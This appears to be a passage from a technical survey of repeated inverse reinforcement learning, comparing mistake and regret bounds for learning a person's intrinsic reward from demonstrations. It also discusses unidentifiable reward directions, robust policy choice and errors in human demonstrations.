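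s = √(vᵀH⁻¹v), then H ← H + (τ/s)·vvᵀ, then p ← p + α·H⁻¹v,

where τ and α are fixed constants. The step is long in directions that have come up rarely and short in familiar ones.

The proof tracks the squared distance between p and θ⋆, measured with H. A round with a large loss reduces this distance in proportion to the loss, but the step itself can add at most α²s². Cai and colleagues show that the s² terms sum to at most 4d/τ, however many rounds there are. Since the squared distance can't become negative, the total loss must also be finite. They report that an automated system built on the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the main result from an initial prompt, and that they then verified the proofs.

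Two further papers settled how the regret depends on d. When θ⋆ and all the options have length at most 1, no learner can guarantee regret below √d. An adversary can ask one question about each coordinate of a random θ⋆ whose entries are all 1/√d or −1/√d, and the learner will get half of the answers wrong on average. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) matched this order with a randomized learner, but the constant is about two million and the learner is not guaranteed to run in polynomial time.

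Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization*, then reached it with a practical amount of computation, keeping regret below 13√d. They start from Cai and colleagues' method, in which every update to H is permanent. An old update keeps inflating the measured distance to θ⋆ even after p has moved far from where the learner made that update, which forces the learner to take small steps. Gupta and colleagues cancel an update as soon as p has moved far enough in its direction, so the learner can take longer steps.

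The mistake bounds in the table assume that θ⋆ lies in the cube. The regret bounds assume that θ⋆ has length at most 1, and they omit constant factors. The last column includes the planning or optimization needed to pick a policy only where it dominates.

| Method | Limit | What the human reveals | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amin and colleagues, ellipsoid | 2d(d + 1)·ln(4√d/ε) mistakes | A verdict every round, her occupancy after a mistake | d² per mistake |
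| Centroid of what the cuts leave | 2.2·d·ln(4/ε) mistakes | The same | One centroid per mistake |
| Bärmann, Pokutta and Schneider | √T regret | Her choice every round | d per round |
| Besbes and colleagues | d⁴·log T regret | Her choice every round | Polynomial in d and T |
| Gollapudi and colleagues, thickened centroid | d·log T regret | Her choice every round | Polynomial in d and T |
| Gollapudi and colleagues, inner ellipsoid | exp(d·log d) regret | Her choice every round | Polynomial in d and T |
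| *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* | d·log T regret | Her choice every round | d² and a projection per round |
| *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness* | d·log T regret | Her choice every round | d² per round |
| Dewasurendra | d regret | Her choice every round | About T^d per round |
| Cai and colleagues | d regret | Her choice every round | d² per round |
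| Sakaue, matrix weights | √d regret on average | Her choice every round | Up to (dT)^O(d) optimizations per round |
| Gupta and colleagues | √d regret | Her choice every round | d²·log T per round on average, in the faster version |

The thickened centroid runs in polynomial time but can still be slow. Cai and colleagues estimate that it takes on the order of d⁵T³ operations per round. With nine unknown rewards (d = 9) and a thousand tasks (T = 1,000), that is about 6 × 10¹³ operations for a single recommendation.

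The learner's initial knowledge of θ⋆ also matters. *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (Sakaue, 2026) extends the method of Gupta and colleagues to other sets of possible rewards and to humans whose choices aren't optimal. If the human chooses optimally and the learner knows that the entries of θ⋆ are nonnegative and add up to 1, the regret grows only with log(d + 1).

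### Applying the regret bounds to the repeated problem

The regret papers leave out the task reward, but the method of Gupta and colleagues works with one. If the learner plans with p + R, then R cancels, just as it does in the ellipsoid proof, and the loss in each round is at most (θ⋆ − p) · (x⋆ − x). The scale does change. A reward in the cube can have a length of √d instead of 1, which turns a regret of order √d into one of order d. Two occupancy vectors are never more than √2 apart, and with this the constants of Gupta and colleagues give

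total loss ≤ 9.02·d

over any number of tasks. For nine unknown rewards, the learner loses at most 81 in total. After 81,000 tasks, its average loss is at most 0.001 per task.

This order is also the best possible. Suppose every θ⋆(j) is 1 or −1 at random, and in each of d tasks the learner chooses between the reference state and a new state j. Each choice has a one-half chance of being wrong, and a wrong choice adds 1 to the loss, so the expected loss is d/2, or 4.5 when d = 9. Dewasurendra gives this argument for a similar class of rewards.

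#### From mistakes to total loss

A limit on mistakes also gives a limit on regret. Set ε = 1/T, so that all the rounds that don't count as mistakes lose at most 1 in total. Each mistake loses at most 4, because the center and θ⋆ both lie in the cube and so differ by at most 2 in any coordinate, while the absolute values of the entries of x⋆ − x add up to at most 2. The regret of the ellipsoid algorithm is therefore at most

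8d(d + 1)·ln(4√d·T) + 1,

which is of order d²·log(dT). With nine rewards and a million tasks, this is about 11,700, compared with 81 from the newer method. The conversion is also demanding for the human. She has to notice every loss larger than a millionth, and the learner has to know the number of tasks in advance.

#### From total loss to mistakes

A regret bound also limits the number of mistakes to regret/ε, because each mistake adds more than ε to the regret. The two protocols give different feedback, but the conversion still works for a method whose regret bound holds for every sequence of any length. The learner gets a demonstration only when it makes a mistake, so it can run the method on those rounds alone and leave its estimate unchanged in between. By this argument, the method of Gupta and colleagues makes at most 9.02·d/ε mistakes.

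The next table compares the limits on mistakes, rounded, for two numbers of unknown rewards and two tolerances.

| | d = 9, ε = 0.1 | d = 9, ε = 0.01 | d = 99, ε = 0.1 | d = 99, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellipsoid | 860 | 1,280 | 119,000 | 164,000 |
| Regret of Gupta and colleagues, divided by ε | 810 | 8,100 | 8,900 | 89,000 |
| Centroid | 72 | 117 | 796 | 1,290 |
| Forced by the adversary, on average | 4.5 | 11 | 50 | 124 |

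The centroid has the lowest limit in every column, and the only reason to use another method is that the centroid takes more computation. Of the other two methods, the ellipsoid is better when there are few unknown rewards and the tolerance is strict, while the regret method is better when there are many unknown rewards and the tolerance is loose. The actual worst case lies between the last two rows, which differ by a factor of 10 to 16.

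With no tolerance, the number of mistakes has no limit in general, even though the total loss stays finite. An adversary that keeps recentering the interval for a single state can cause infinitely many mistakes, with losses of at most 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which total at most 2. Extra structure in the tasks can rule this out. Sakaue cites a 2026 result by Kitaoka in which the options have bounded whole-number coordinates, θ⋆ consists of nonnegative weights that add up to 1, and the best option is always unique. Under those conditions, a learner that sees the human's choice in every round makes only finitely many suboptimal recommendations, however small the loss from each.

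## What an unfavorable sequence of tasks leaves unidentified

A learner can stop making mistakes without having identified θ⋆. For instance, if the same task keeps recurring, the learner can copy one demonstration every time. Suppose the person from the earlier examples, whose rewards are 0 in A, 0.3 in B and −0.6 in C, chooses every day between staying in A and settling in B, with a task reward of −0.1 in B. Her demonstration shows only that B is worth at least 0.1 to her, so C could still be better or worse for her than both A and B.

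The ellipsoid algorithm may need more than one demonstration even here, because it doesn't copy demonstrations. After each mistake, it moves its estimate by a fixed fraction of the region's width, which may be too little to change its choice. If a person values B at 0.9 and the task reward there is −0.6, the algorithm stays in A twice before it goes to B. A learner that also stores the person's demonstrations, and replays one whenever the same task returns, avoids the second mistake.

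### A sequence that avoids one state

Varying the tasks doesn't help if they never involve C. Suppose every task is a choice between A and B, and only the task reward in B changes. With a tolerance of ε = 0.1, an adversary can cause these three mistakes:

| Task reward in B | Learner's choice | Her choice | New estimate (B, C) | Region's reach from its center (B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.10 | A | B | (0.47, 0) | 0.94, 1.63 |
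| −0.45 | B | A | (0.16, 0) | 0.63, 1.89 |
| −0.18 | A | B | (0.37, 0) | 0.42, 2.18 |

The estimate for B is now off by 0.07. The learner can lose no more reward than that when choosing between A and B, so it would make no mistakes in a million more such tasks. The estimate for C has stayed at 0. The region has lost more than half its area, but it has become longer in the C direction because each new ellipse is narrower and taller than the one before.

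A later task lets the learner stay in A or settle in C, with a task reward of 0.01 in C. The learner goes to C because it values C at 0.01. The true value is −0.59, so it loses 0.59, about six times the tolerance. If the sequence had avoided two states, one worth −1 and the other 1, the learner could have lost almost 2 when choosing between them.

The learner could have detected the danger in advance, because the tasks it has faced are enough to work out that C may still be worth anything from −1 to 1. The ellipsoid algorithm ignores this uncertainty when it acts, because it plans as if the center of the region were the true reward.

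### Directions that no choice reveals

Part of the intrinsic reward can stay unidentified even when no state is missing from the tasks. Suppose that in an environment, every available policy's occupancy x has the same dot product with a vector v. Adding t·v to the intrinsic reward then changes every policy's value by the same amount, t·(v · x), so the optimal policies stay the same for any t and any task reward R. Demonstrations in this environment therefore give no information about the intrinsic reward along v. The same is true of a sequence of tasks as long as the condition holds in each of them, even if the dot product differs from one task to the next.

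The additive constant from the discussion of behavioral equivalence is the one direction that stays hidden in every environment. Other hidden directions depend on the environment:

- In an uncontrolled environment, all policies have the same occupancy, so every direction is hidden. A passenger locked in a moving train reveals nothing about where she would like to go.
- If nobody can reach a state, every policy has an occupancy of 0 there, and the reward of that state is hidden. Such rewards are one source of the lasting bias that Villin and colleagues allow for in new environments.

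A hidden direction can also mix several states. In a corridor where the person cannot stop in B, she either stays in A or walks through B to C and remains there. With γ = 0.8, the two policies have occupancies (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.8) in B and C, so θ⋆(B) and θ⋆(C) affect her choice only through the sum 0.2·θ⋆(B) + 0.8·θ⋆(C). For the person in the example, this sum is −0.42. Someone with rewards of −1 in B and −0.275 in C has the same sum and would behave identically under every R.

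Suppose the ellipsoid learner has learned the total exactly. Every cut was perpendicular to (0.2, 0.8), so its estimate has moved only in that direction and is now −0.12 for B and −0.49 for C. The estimate has the wrong sign for B, although the learner predicts her behavior in the corridor perfectly. If a later task lets her settle in B, with a task reward of 0.12 there, the learner stays in A and loses 0.42.

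### When no mistake is possible anymore

According to Amin and colleagues' Proposition 2, a learner that can't choose its tasks has identified θ⋆ to within ε in every state if no possible task could cause it to make another mistake, however it breaks ties.

To prove this, suppose the estimate c is off by more than ε in some state j. Consider a task with R = −c, in which the learner can stay in the reference state or settle in j. Both options look worth 0 to the learner, so it might pick either. Their true values differ by |θ⋆(j) − c(j)|, which is more than ε, so the learner can still make another mistake by picking the worse one. An adversary that knows θ⋆ can also break the tie by shifting R(j) slightly, so that the learner strictly prefers the wrong option.

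A partial converse holds. A learner's loss is at most twice the largest error in its reward estimate, so once the estimate is within ε/2 of θ⋆ in every state, no task can cause a mistake.

The learner cannot make this condition hold, because it makes mistakes only in the tasks it receives, and an adversary can withhold the tasks that would expose its errors. It also cannot verify that the condition holds, because the condition covers tasks it never received as well.

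In the example with choices between A and B, the ellipsoid algorithm can't verify that its estimate for B is good, because its region still allows B to be worth anything from −0.05 to 0.79. The region shrinks only after a mistake, and these choices can't cause another one, so more of them won't narrow the range.

A learner could get more information from the rounds in which the human is satisfied. Suppose R(j) almost exactly cancels the estimate c(j), the learner settles in j, and the human is satisfied. Then θ⋆(j) can't be much less than c(j) − ε. If the learner stays in the reference state in a similar task and she is satisfied again, θ⋆(j) can't be much more than c(j) + ε. Eighteen such rounds, two per state, would confirm an estimate of nine unknown rewards, but only if someone sets those tasks.

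### A fixed environment with chosen task rewards

Amin and colleagues also study an intermediate case, in which the environment is fixed but the learner chooses the task reward R. The learner still proposes a policy in each round, and the human demonstrates only after a mistake.

No choice of R can reveal a hidden direction, so the policies have to differ in every direction. To measure how much they differ, take K policies and write their occupancies, without the reference state, as the columns of a matrix X. Subtract the average column from each. The spread of X is the d-th largest singular value of the result, where d is the number of unknown rewards. Equivalently, it is the smallest value of

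√( Σᵢ (u · (xᵢ − x̄))² )

over all directions u of length 1, where x̄ is the average occupancy. The spread is zero exactly when these policies leave some direction hidden. It is always zero if there are fewer than d + 1 of them.

Theorem 4 states that if the spread is above zero, some sequence of O(d² log(d/ε)) task rewards, with suitable tie-breaks, brings the error in every state down to at most

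ε·√((K − 1)/2) / spread(X).

Two environments with three policies each show how much the spread matters. In both, the person can stay in A or settle in B. The third policy lets her settle in C in the open environment, but in the slippery one it takes her to B with probability 0.9 and to C with probability 0.1.

| | Open environment | Slippery environment |
|---|---|---|
| Occupancies in B and C | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.9, 0.1) |
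| Spread | 0.58 | 0.074 |
| Error allowed by Theorem 4 | 1.7ε | 13.5ε |
| Largest error that causes no mistake | ε | 10ε |

In the open environment, the average occupancy is (1/3, 1/3). The policies differ least along the diagonal (1, 1)/√2, where they deviate from the average by −0.47, 0.24 and 0.24. The squares of these deviations add up to 1/3, which has a square root of 0.58. With K = 3, the factor √((K − 1)/2) is 1, so the theorem allows an error of ε/0.58, or 1.7ε.

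The last row follows from comparing the policies directly. In the slippery environment, no policy spends more than a tenth of its time in C, so an error of 10ε in the reward for C changes any policy's value by at most ε. With ε = 0.1, the theorem's limit there is 1.35, which is useless because an estimate of 0 is never off by more than 1.

A stricter tolerance can make up for a small spread. Guaranteeing the same error of 0.17 in the slippery environment as in the open one requires lowering ε from 0.1 to about 0.013. The limit on mistakes rises only from 48 to 73, but the human has to notice losses about eight times smaller.

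#### Breaking ties without luck

In the proof of Theorem 4, the learner always sets R = −c, where c is its current estimate, so every policy has an estimated value of 0. If the estimate is off by more than the theorem allows, at least two of the K policies differ in true value by more than ε, so choosing the worst one is a mistake. The human then demonstrates, and the learner cuts its region as before. Since the number of mistakes is limited, the estimate must eventually fall within the theorem's error bound.

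The learner knows c, so it can set these task rewards itself, but it can't identify the worst policy without knowing θ⋆. Theorem 4 assumes that the learner breaks every tie in favor of the worst policy, so the theorem proves only that a lucky sequence exists.

Random tie-breaking would make the search slower. While the estimate is too far off, a random pick among K policies has at least a 1/K chance of being a mistake, so each mistake takes at most K rounds on average. K can be enormous if the learner picks from every policy. But the theorem also holds for any subset of the policies, and all of them tie, so the learner can restrict itself to d + 1 policies that differ in every direction. For nine unknown rewards and ε = 0.1, random tie-breaking then raises the limit from about 860 rounds to about 8,600 rounds on average.

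Trying the ten policies in turn is better than picking at random. The learner keeps R fixed and proposes one policy after another until the human objects. If the estimate is too far off, she must object within ten rounds. If she accepts all ten, no two of them differ in true value by more than ε once R is included, so the estimate is as accurate as the theorem guarantees and the learner can stop. This takes at most about 8,610 rounds.

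### Acting on what remains

The learner has to propose a policy even when the task depends on a reward that is still uncertain. Planning with an arbitrary reward consistent with the observed behavior is risky, because another reward in the consistent set might favor the opposite policy. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss, meaning the largest loss the policy could incur under any reward in the set.

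Suppose the learner knows only that C is worth between −1 and 1, and a task offers a choice between A and C and adds a task reward of 0.2 in C. The total reward in C is then between −0.8 and 1.2. The table compares three policies, and its last column is based on the assumption that all values in that range are equally likely.

| Policy | Worst-case loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 1.20 | 0.36 |
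| Go to C | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Go to C with probability 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.24 |

The robust choice is to randomize. Lazzati and Metelli call the worst-case loss of this choice, here 0.48, the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the task. If it is too high, even the most cautious policy might do badly, so they advise collecting more feedback. A learner that doesn't choose its own tasks can't follow this advice in time, because the human demonstrates only after the learner has made a mistake.

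The number is still useful because it separates harmless from dangerous ambiguity. The ambiguity tolerance of Skalse and colleagues tests whether all the remaining rewards lead to the same optimal policy. Lazzati and Metelli point out that rewards can fail this test even when one policy is nearly optimal under all of them. In their example, with the gap set to 0.1, one option is worth 1 under the first reward and 0.9 under the second, while another is worth 0 and 1. The optimal options differ, but choosing the first option never loses more than 0.1.

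Mixing the two options equally, which Lazzati and Metelli suggest as the robust choice, is wrong when the gap is small because it could lose 0.5. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss takes the safe option ten times out of eleven and loses at most about 0.09.

Finding the robust policy in a large environment is generally hard. Lazzati and Metelli give an efficient algorithm, Rob-ReL, for the narrower problem of estimating how much better one given policy is than another. It can combine demonstrations from several environments with comparisons of trajectories or policies. It computes the largest and smallest differences in value among the rewards consistent with this data, and returns the midpoint. The largest possible error is half the distance between the two extremes.

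Given finite data, Rob-ReL comes within a chosen error of this guarantee with high probability. The samples and computing steps it needs grow polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof assumes that at least one reward fits all the feedback with some margin.

In their illustration, a simulated person, Alice, values three kinds of object on a road. From six pieces of feedback, the algorithm estimated her preference for one policy over another at 0.20, with an error of at most 0.82. The true value was 0.39, but the possible values ran from −0.62 to 1.02, so the feedback didn't determine which policy she preferred. The algorithm's error bound showed this uncertainty, whereas an arbitrary reward consistent with the feedback could have been off by 1.64 without any warning.

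#### Averaging over the remaining rewards

A less cautious learner can minimize its average loss by planning with the average of the remaining rewards, as in the 2024 rule for choosing environments. In the example, the average reward in C is 0.2, so the learner goes there. This choice has the lowest average loss in the table, but the learner could lose 0.80.

The difficulty is deciding what to average over. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study rewards that may depend on the action. They prove that treating all rewards in a cube as equally likely can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others. They replace the cube with a set that limits the values and advantages a reward can produce, where an action's advantage is its value compared with the best action's. Within this set, every deterministic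 policy is optimal for an equal volume of rewards.

The average of the rewards in this set that fit the demonstrations, their centroid, has a simple formula. For an optimal demonstrator, after rescaling, it gives

- 1 to the action she takes in each state she visits,
- 0 to her other actions there,
- 1/|A| to every action in states she never visits, where |A| is the number of actions.

For an entropy-regularized demonstrator who visits every state, the centroid is log π(a|s), the logarithm of her action probabilities.

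If the learner has the right model of the demonstrator, planning with the centroid in her original environment gives a policy that is optimal for her true reward. The formula also needs little data. Suppose an optimal demonstrator can visit 20 states and reaches each in at least a tenth of her trajectories. Then 60 trajectories are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95 percent probability, provided each trajectory has at least as many steps as the environment has states.

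In a new environment, the policy is optimal only on average over the chosen set, and it can be far from what a particular person wants. The centroid rewards her actions whether or not she took them for their effects. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of every movement in a 10-by-10 grid, the centroid's policy still tended to repeat the demonstrator's actions. In the earlier two-state example, the centroid would have the same flaw as the wrong anchor, because it would reward aiming for B when the person likes B itself.

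A learner that knows the reward depends only on the state can avoid this by averaging over state rewards alone. The centroid learner from the mistake bounds already does so, because it acts on the average of the state rewards that remain after its cuts. It starts from a cube, so the objection that a cube treats policies unequally applies to it too. But the proposed replacement for the cube depends on the environment, and Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that a set that treats policies equally in one environment may not in another. They describe the replacement as a mathematical tool, not as a belief about the demonstrator. For one person in many environments, a cube of state rewards at least stays the same from task to task.

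The person in the example has a total reward of −0.4 in C. She would lose 0.4 under the averaging rule and 0.24 under the robust one. Both losses exceed ε = 0.1, so both count as mistakes. She would then demonstrate staying in A, which would give the learner its first evidence about C.

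## What the human must supply, and what happens when the human errs

The learner can rely on that evidence only if the demonstration shows what is really best for the person. In the repeated problem, Amin and colleagues assume that:

- She acts optimally for θ⋆ + R in every task, however complicated the task is.
- Her intrinsic reward θ⋆ never changes.
- She and the learner both know the task reward R, and she adds it to θ⋆ at full weight.
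- When tasks arrive from outside, she judges every policy the learner proposes and objects exactly when the loss exceeds ε.

Each demonstration rules out rewards permanently, so the learner can't adapt if the person's preferences change. In the binary search example, three demonstrations place the reward of B between 0.25 and 0.5. If the person's reward for B then drops to −0.3, no later demonstration can bring the estimate below 0.25.

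Adding R to θ⋆ also means that a large enough task reward can outweigh any intrinsic objection. Amin and colleagues mention moral and legal principles as examples of what a person brings to all her tasks. But no state has an intrinsic reward below −1, and the reference state has 0, so a task reward of 1.1 in any state makes that state better than the reference state. A principle that she would not break for any reward doesn't fit the model unless someone keeps the task rewards small.

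### Is a one-bit verdict a small demand?

Amin and colleagues' defense is that the human's verdict is only one bit and that a shortfall she doesn't notice arguably should not count as a mistake.

The human's answer is one bit, but working it out can be as hard as doing the task, because she has to compare the expected value of the learner's policy with that of the best policy. Suppose the learner's policy has a 20 percent chance of ending in a state worth −1 to her, while the best policy always ends in a state worth 0. Four runs out of five look fine, but the expected loss is 0.2, twice a tolerance of 0.1.

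The second argument is right about the algorithm but not about her welfare. When she overlooks a mistake, the ellipsoid learner leaves its region unchanged, so θ⋆ stays inside and the limit on noticed mistakes still holds. But that limit no longer restricts her total loss. If the same task comes back every day and she overlooks a loss of 0.2 each time, the learner never changes its policy, and she loses 73 over a year without a single mistake being counted.

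Overlooked mistakes are more harmful if the learner treats the human's silence as evidence. Earlier, eighteen satisfied verdicts were enough to confirm an estimate of nine rewards, but an inattentive human could give all eighteen to a wrong estimate. The learner can't distinguish approval from inattention, so it can't tell when she may safely stop supervising.

The human may also object when the loss is below ε. If she then demonstrates an optimal policy, the cut keeps θ⋆ but may remove part of the small cube around it, as with the near ties in the regret setting. The proof of the limit then no longer works.

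### How good a demonstration has to be

The ellipsoid algorithm still works if each demonstration falls short of the human's best policy by at most κ, where κ is less than ε. After a mistake, the best policy beats the learner's by more than ε, so the demonstration beats it by more than ε − κ, and the proof holds with ε − κ in place of ε. For nine unknown rewards and ε = 0.1, a shortfall of up to 0.05 raises the limit from about 860 mistakes to about 990. But if the human demonstrates a policy worse than the learner's, the cut can remove the true reward, θ⋆.

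The binary search has no such margin, because it never revisits an answer. If the person in the example absent-mindedly leaves B in the first task, the estimate for B can never rise above 0, even though the true reward is 0.3.

Each demonstration contains so many answers that even a careful person will get some wrong. In the example with 101 states, seven demonstrations contain 700 answers, so someone who errs on one in ten gets about 70 wrong.

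If her errors are independent, the learner can set each task several times and take the majority answer. If she errs one time in ten and the learner sets each task once, all seven answers about a given state are right only 48 percent of the time. Setting each task three times raises this to 82 percent, and five times to 94 percent. Repetition doesn't help against an error she makes every time, such as misjudging a probability.

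### When she shows a single trajectory

The limit on mistakes also assumes that a demonstration reveals the full occupancy of the human's policy. In practice, a person usually shows only one trajectory, and the learner also produces only one. Amin and colleagues adapt the ellipsoid algorithm to this case.

Because luck affects how a single run turns out, the human no longer judges the policy as a whole. She checks each action instead. Let V⋆(s) be the value of acting optimally from state s, and let Q⋆(s, a) be the value of taking action a first and acting optimally afterwards. An action is a mistake if

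Q⋆(s, a) < V⋆(s) − ε.

This weakens the argument that her verdict is only one bit, since she now has to give one for every step.

After a mistake, the human demonstrates from the state where it happened. If she started again from the beginning, she might never reach that state. For example, if the learner took a wrong turn at a diversion that appears in one run out of ten, nine out of ten fresh runs would have no diversion. The comparison could also be biased, because the runs in which she spots a mistake are not typical. Her fresh run might even collect less reward on average than the learner's.

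A demonstration from s is equivalent to one in a new task that starts in s. If the learner's policy π takes a bad action a there, then

V^π(s) ≤ Q⋆(s, a) < V⋆(s) − ε,

so the policy also counts as a mistake in the new task. The original theorem covers any sequence of tasks, including these.

This protocol is natural in a car with dual controls, where the human can take over. In other settings, someone may have to restore the situation before she can demonstrate. She may also have little practice in states she would never have reached herself, so her demonstrations could be worst where the learner needs them.

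#### Why the learner pools its mistakes

A single trajectory can be misleading. If the human aims for a destination that she reaches only 60 percent of the time and misses it, her trajectory seems to show that she wanted to end up somewhere else. A cut based on that trajectory could remove θ⋆.

The learner therefore keeps its estimate c fixed until it has made n mistakes. It then adds up the occupancies of the human's n trajectories, subtracts the expected occupancies of its own policies started from the same states, and makes one cut based on the total. The mistakes can come from different tasks because, for each mistake, the expected difference v between the human's occupancy and the learner's satisfies (θ⋆ − c) · v > ε with the same c, so the average difference does too.

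The proof divides this margin of ε into three parts. Cutting off her trajectories after H steps uses up at most ε/3. With γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.1, the theorem sets H at 24. Random variation uses up at most another ε/3 with high probability if the batch is large enough. At least ε/3 remains, which is enough to keep θ⋆ and a small cube around it.

The error in an average of n samples shrinks like 1/√n, so the batch size has to be of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The number of cuts is of order d², so the total number of mistakes is of order

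d²/ε²,

again up to logarithmic factors. Halving the tolerance therefore roughly quadruples the limit, whereas with full occupancies it added only about 125 mistakes for nine unknown rewards. Acting on the centroid instead of the ellipsoid's center would remove one factor of d here as well, because the argument about the margin works for any point in the cube.

A drawback of pooling is that if the same task keeps coming back, the learner repeats an action the human has already corrected until the batch is full. Pooling also gives some protection against her mistakes. If her policies fall short of the best by less than ε/3 on average, the pooled cut still keeps θ⋆.

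### Allowing for errors in the model

A learner that expects some errors doesn't have to rule out any reward permanently. Suppose B is worth either 0.3 or −0.3, with equal probability, and an entropy-regularized demonstrator with temperature λ = 0.2 chooses between settling in A and settling in B. If B is worth 0.3, she still goes to A 18 percent of the time. After seeing her choose A once, the learner lowers its probability for 0.3 from 50 to 18 percent. If she then chooses B twice, the learner raises that probability to 82 percent.

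This requires knowing the temperature. A known task reward can help measure it, because the log-odds of choosing B over A are (θ⋆(B) + R(B))/λ, so raising R(B) by 0.2 should raise the log-odds by 0.2/λ. But this assumes that she gives R its full weight. Someone who gives R half weight chooses with the same probabilities as someone who gives it full weight but has twice the temperature and twice the intrinsic reward.

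Villin and colleagues analyze their active method when the demonstrator differs from the model, assuming that some reward close to the true one explains her behavior perfectly in every environment on the list. This covers a person who is slightly wrong about the goal, or who is more or less random than the learner thinks. The bound on the learner's loss then gains a term proportional to her own largest loss, under the true reward, in any of those environments. No number of demonstrations removes this term, so the learned reward is only about as good as the demonstrator.

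With the settings of the paper's experiments, the two rewards count as close only if their difference has length at most about 0.000005. If the part of the reward that the list can reveal has length 1, the assumed temperature can be off by only about 0.0005 percent. Like the theorem's warm-up of more than a billion demonstrations, this condition is probably far stricter than necessary, but because of it the theorem doesn't cover realistic errors. The theorem also doesn't cover someone who plans well in open mazes and badly in cluttered ones, unless a single reward explains both.

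#### Bounds on total loss

Work on regret allows for suboptimal choices without a model of how they arise. Let Δ be the total value that the person loses through her own choices over T tasks. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* gives a learner whose regret is of order

d·log T + √(Δ·d·log T).

The learner doesn't need to know Δ. It runs the same basic method with several learning rates in parallel and combines the results.

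This regret compares the learner with what the person actually did. The learner's loss compared with the best choices is larger by Δ. Suppose she loses an average of 0.01 per task over 10,000 tasks, so that Δ = 100. With nine unknown rewards and constant factors left out, the two terms are about 83 and 91, so the learner loses about 174 compared with her and 274 compared with the best choices. If her average shortfall stays the same as the number of tasks grows, the learner eventually does about as well on average as she does.

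Cai and colleagues count only corrupted rounds, in which the person picks something worse by their own standards than what the learner recommended. If C measures the total corruption, the learner's loss in the other rounds is of order d + C over any number of tasks. But the learner has to choose its step size to suit C. Its estimate can travel only a limited distance over its lifetime, so enough corrupted answers can push it too far away to return. After that, as in the binary search, honest answers can't repair the damage, and the learner keeps losing.

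*Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2026) also gives bounds that don't grow with T, but for "M-convex" sets of options, a special kind of set of whole-number vectors. The occupancies available in an environment don't generally form such a set.

### Can behavior separate a reward from the way she pursues it?

All these repairs assume that the learner knows roughly how the person turns her reward into behavior. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes a person as a reward together with a "planner", any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The learner sees only the resulting policy, and every possible reward produces that policy under some planner.

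Several of these explanations are absurd but fit the person's behavior perfectly. The person may want nothing and have a planner that always outputs the observed policy. She may get a reward of 1 for each action she takes and think only one step ahead. Or she may want the opposite of what she seems to want and choose actions that work against it.

A preference for simple explanations would not rule these out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A short addition to a program for the policy yields the first two explanations, so in any reasonable programming language they are close to the simplest that fit. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds very little to the length of any explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would find sensible is longer, because it has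 to specify each of the person's biases and how strong it is. They support this with qualitative arguments.

#### Do more tasks help?

Armstrong and Mindermann write that observing the person in many environments does not necessarily solve the problem, but their formal results cover only a single environment. Repeated inverse reinforcement learning is a natural way to test their claim, because the person stays the same while the tasks change.

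Suppose the human's planner is unknown but the same in every task, and takes the environment E and the total reward as inputs. Then every candidate reward θ fits her behavior in any number of tasks, because some planner maps E and θ + R to whatever she did in each task (E, R). Different tasks never give this planner the same inputs, so it never has to produce two different policies for the same inputs.

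More tasks can still refute some of the simpler explanations:

| Explanation | Fits one task | Fits many tasks |
|---|---|---|
| She gets a reward for each action she takes and thinks one step ahead | Yes | No, if new dynamics change what she does in the same state |
| She picks the policy with the lowest total reward | Yes | Only if R never changes by more than a constant |
| She pursues R but avoids whatever θ rewards | Yes | Yes |
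| She wants only R, but has habits that mimic θ⋆ | Yes | Yes |

Two tasks in the binary search example are enough to rule out the second explanation. The person stays in B when R is 0 and leaves when R is −0.5. If she were minimizing her total reward, B would have to be worth both less than 0, to explain the first choice, and more than 0.5, to explain the second.

The third explanation remains possible because its planner treats the two parts of the reward differently. To rule it out, we must assume that she responds only to the sum θ⋆ + R. This is one of the premises of the repeated problem, but her behavior alone can't justify it.

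The fourth explanation is more realistic. A driver who never boxes in her neighbors may care about them, or she may be in the habit of leaving space. Both predict the same behavior in every task. But if it is only a habit, a self-driving car acting for her has no reason to leave space when doing so makes the trip worse.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the beliefs needed to choose between such explanations "normative assumptions". People constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and expect to win because her cards are strong. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and expect to lose because he seems confident. Watching her play when she knows his hand would seem to show which she wants, but only to someone who assumes that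 she acts sensibly on what she knows.

The objection is weaker if the learner can limit the planner to a small family. For example, if only the temperature is unknown, varying R reveals it. The result then depends on whether the family is close enough to the real person. Skalse and Abate (2023) show in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a model in which better actions are more likely is fairly robust. If the actions the person takes most often in each state are exactly the optimal ones, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies in that environment, even if the model gets the frequencies wrong. The standard models are much less robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities.

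### Evidence from people

Few of the experiments described so far involve people. Amin and colleagues report no experiments. Amin and Singh, Kleine Buening and colleagues, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, and Villin and colleagues all used simulated demonstrators, and Mindermann and colleagues simulated the human answers to their reward-design queries. He and Dragan recruited 14 robotics experts, but the experts revised rewards instead of demonstrating behavior.

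Simulations can show how many demonstrations a learner needs when the premises hold, but they can't test the premises, because a simulated demonstrator has a fixed θ⋆ and gives R its full weight by design. None of these experiments shows whether one intrinsic reward explains a person's choices across different tasks, whether she notices losses above ε, or how well she demonstrates from a state that the learner's mistake has put her in.

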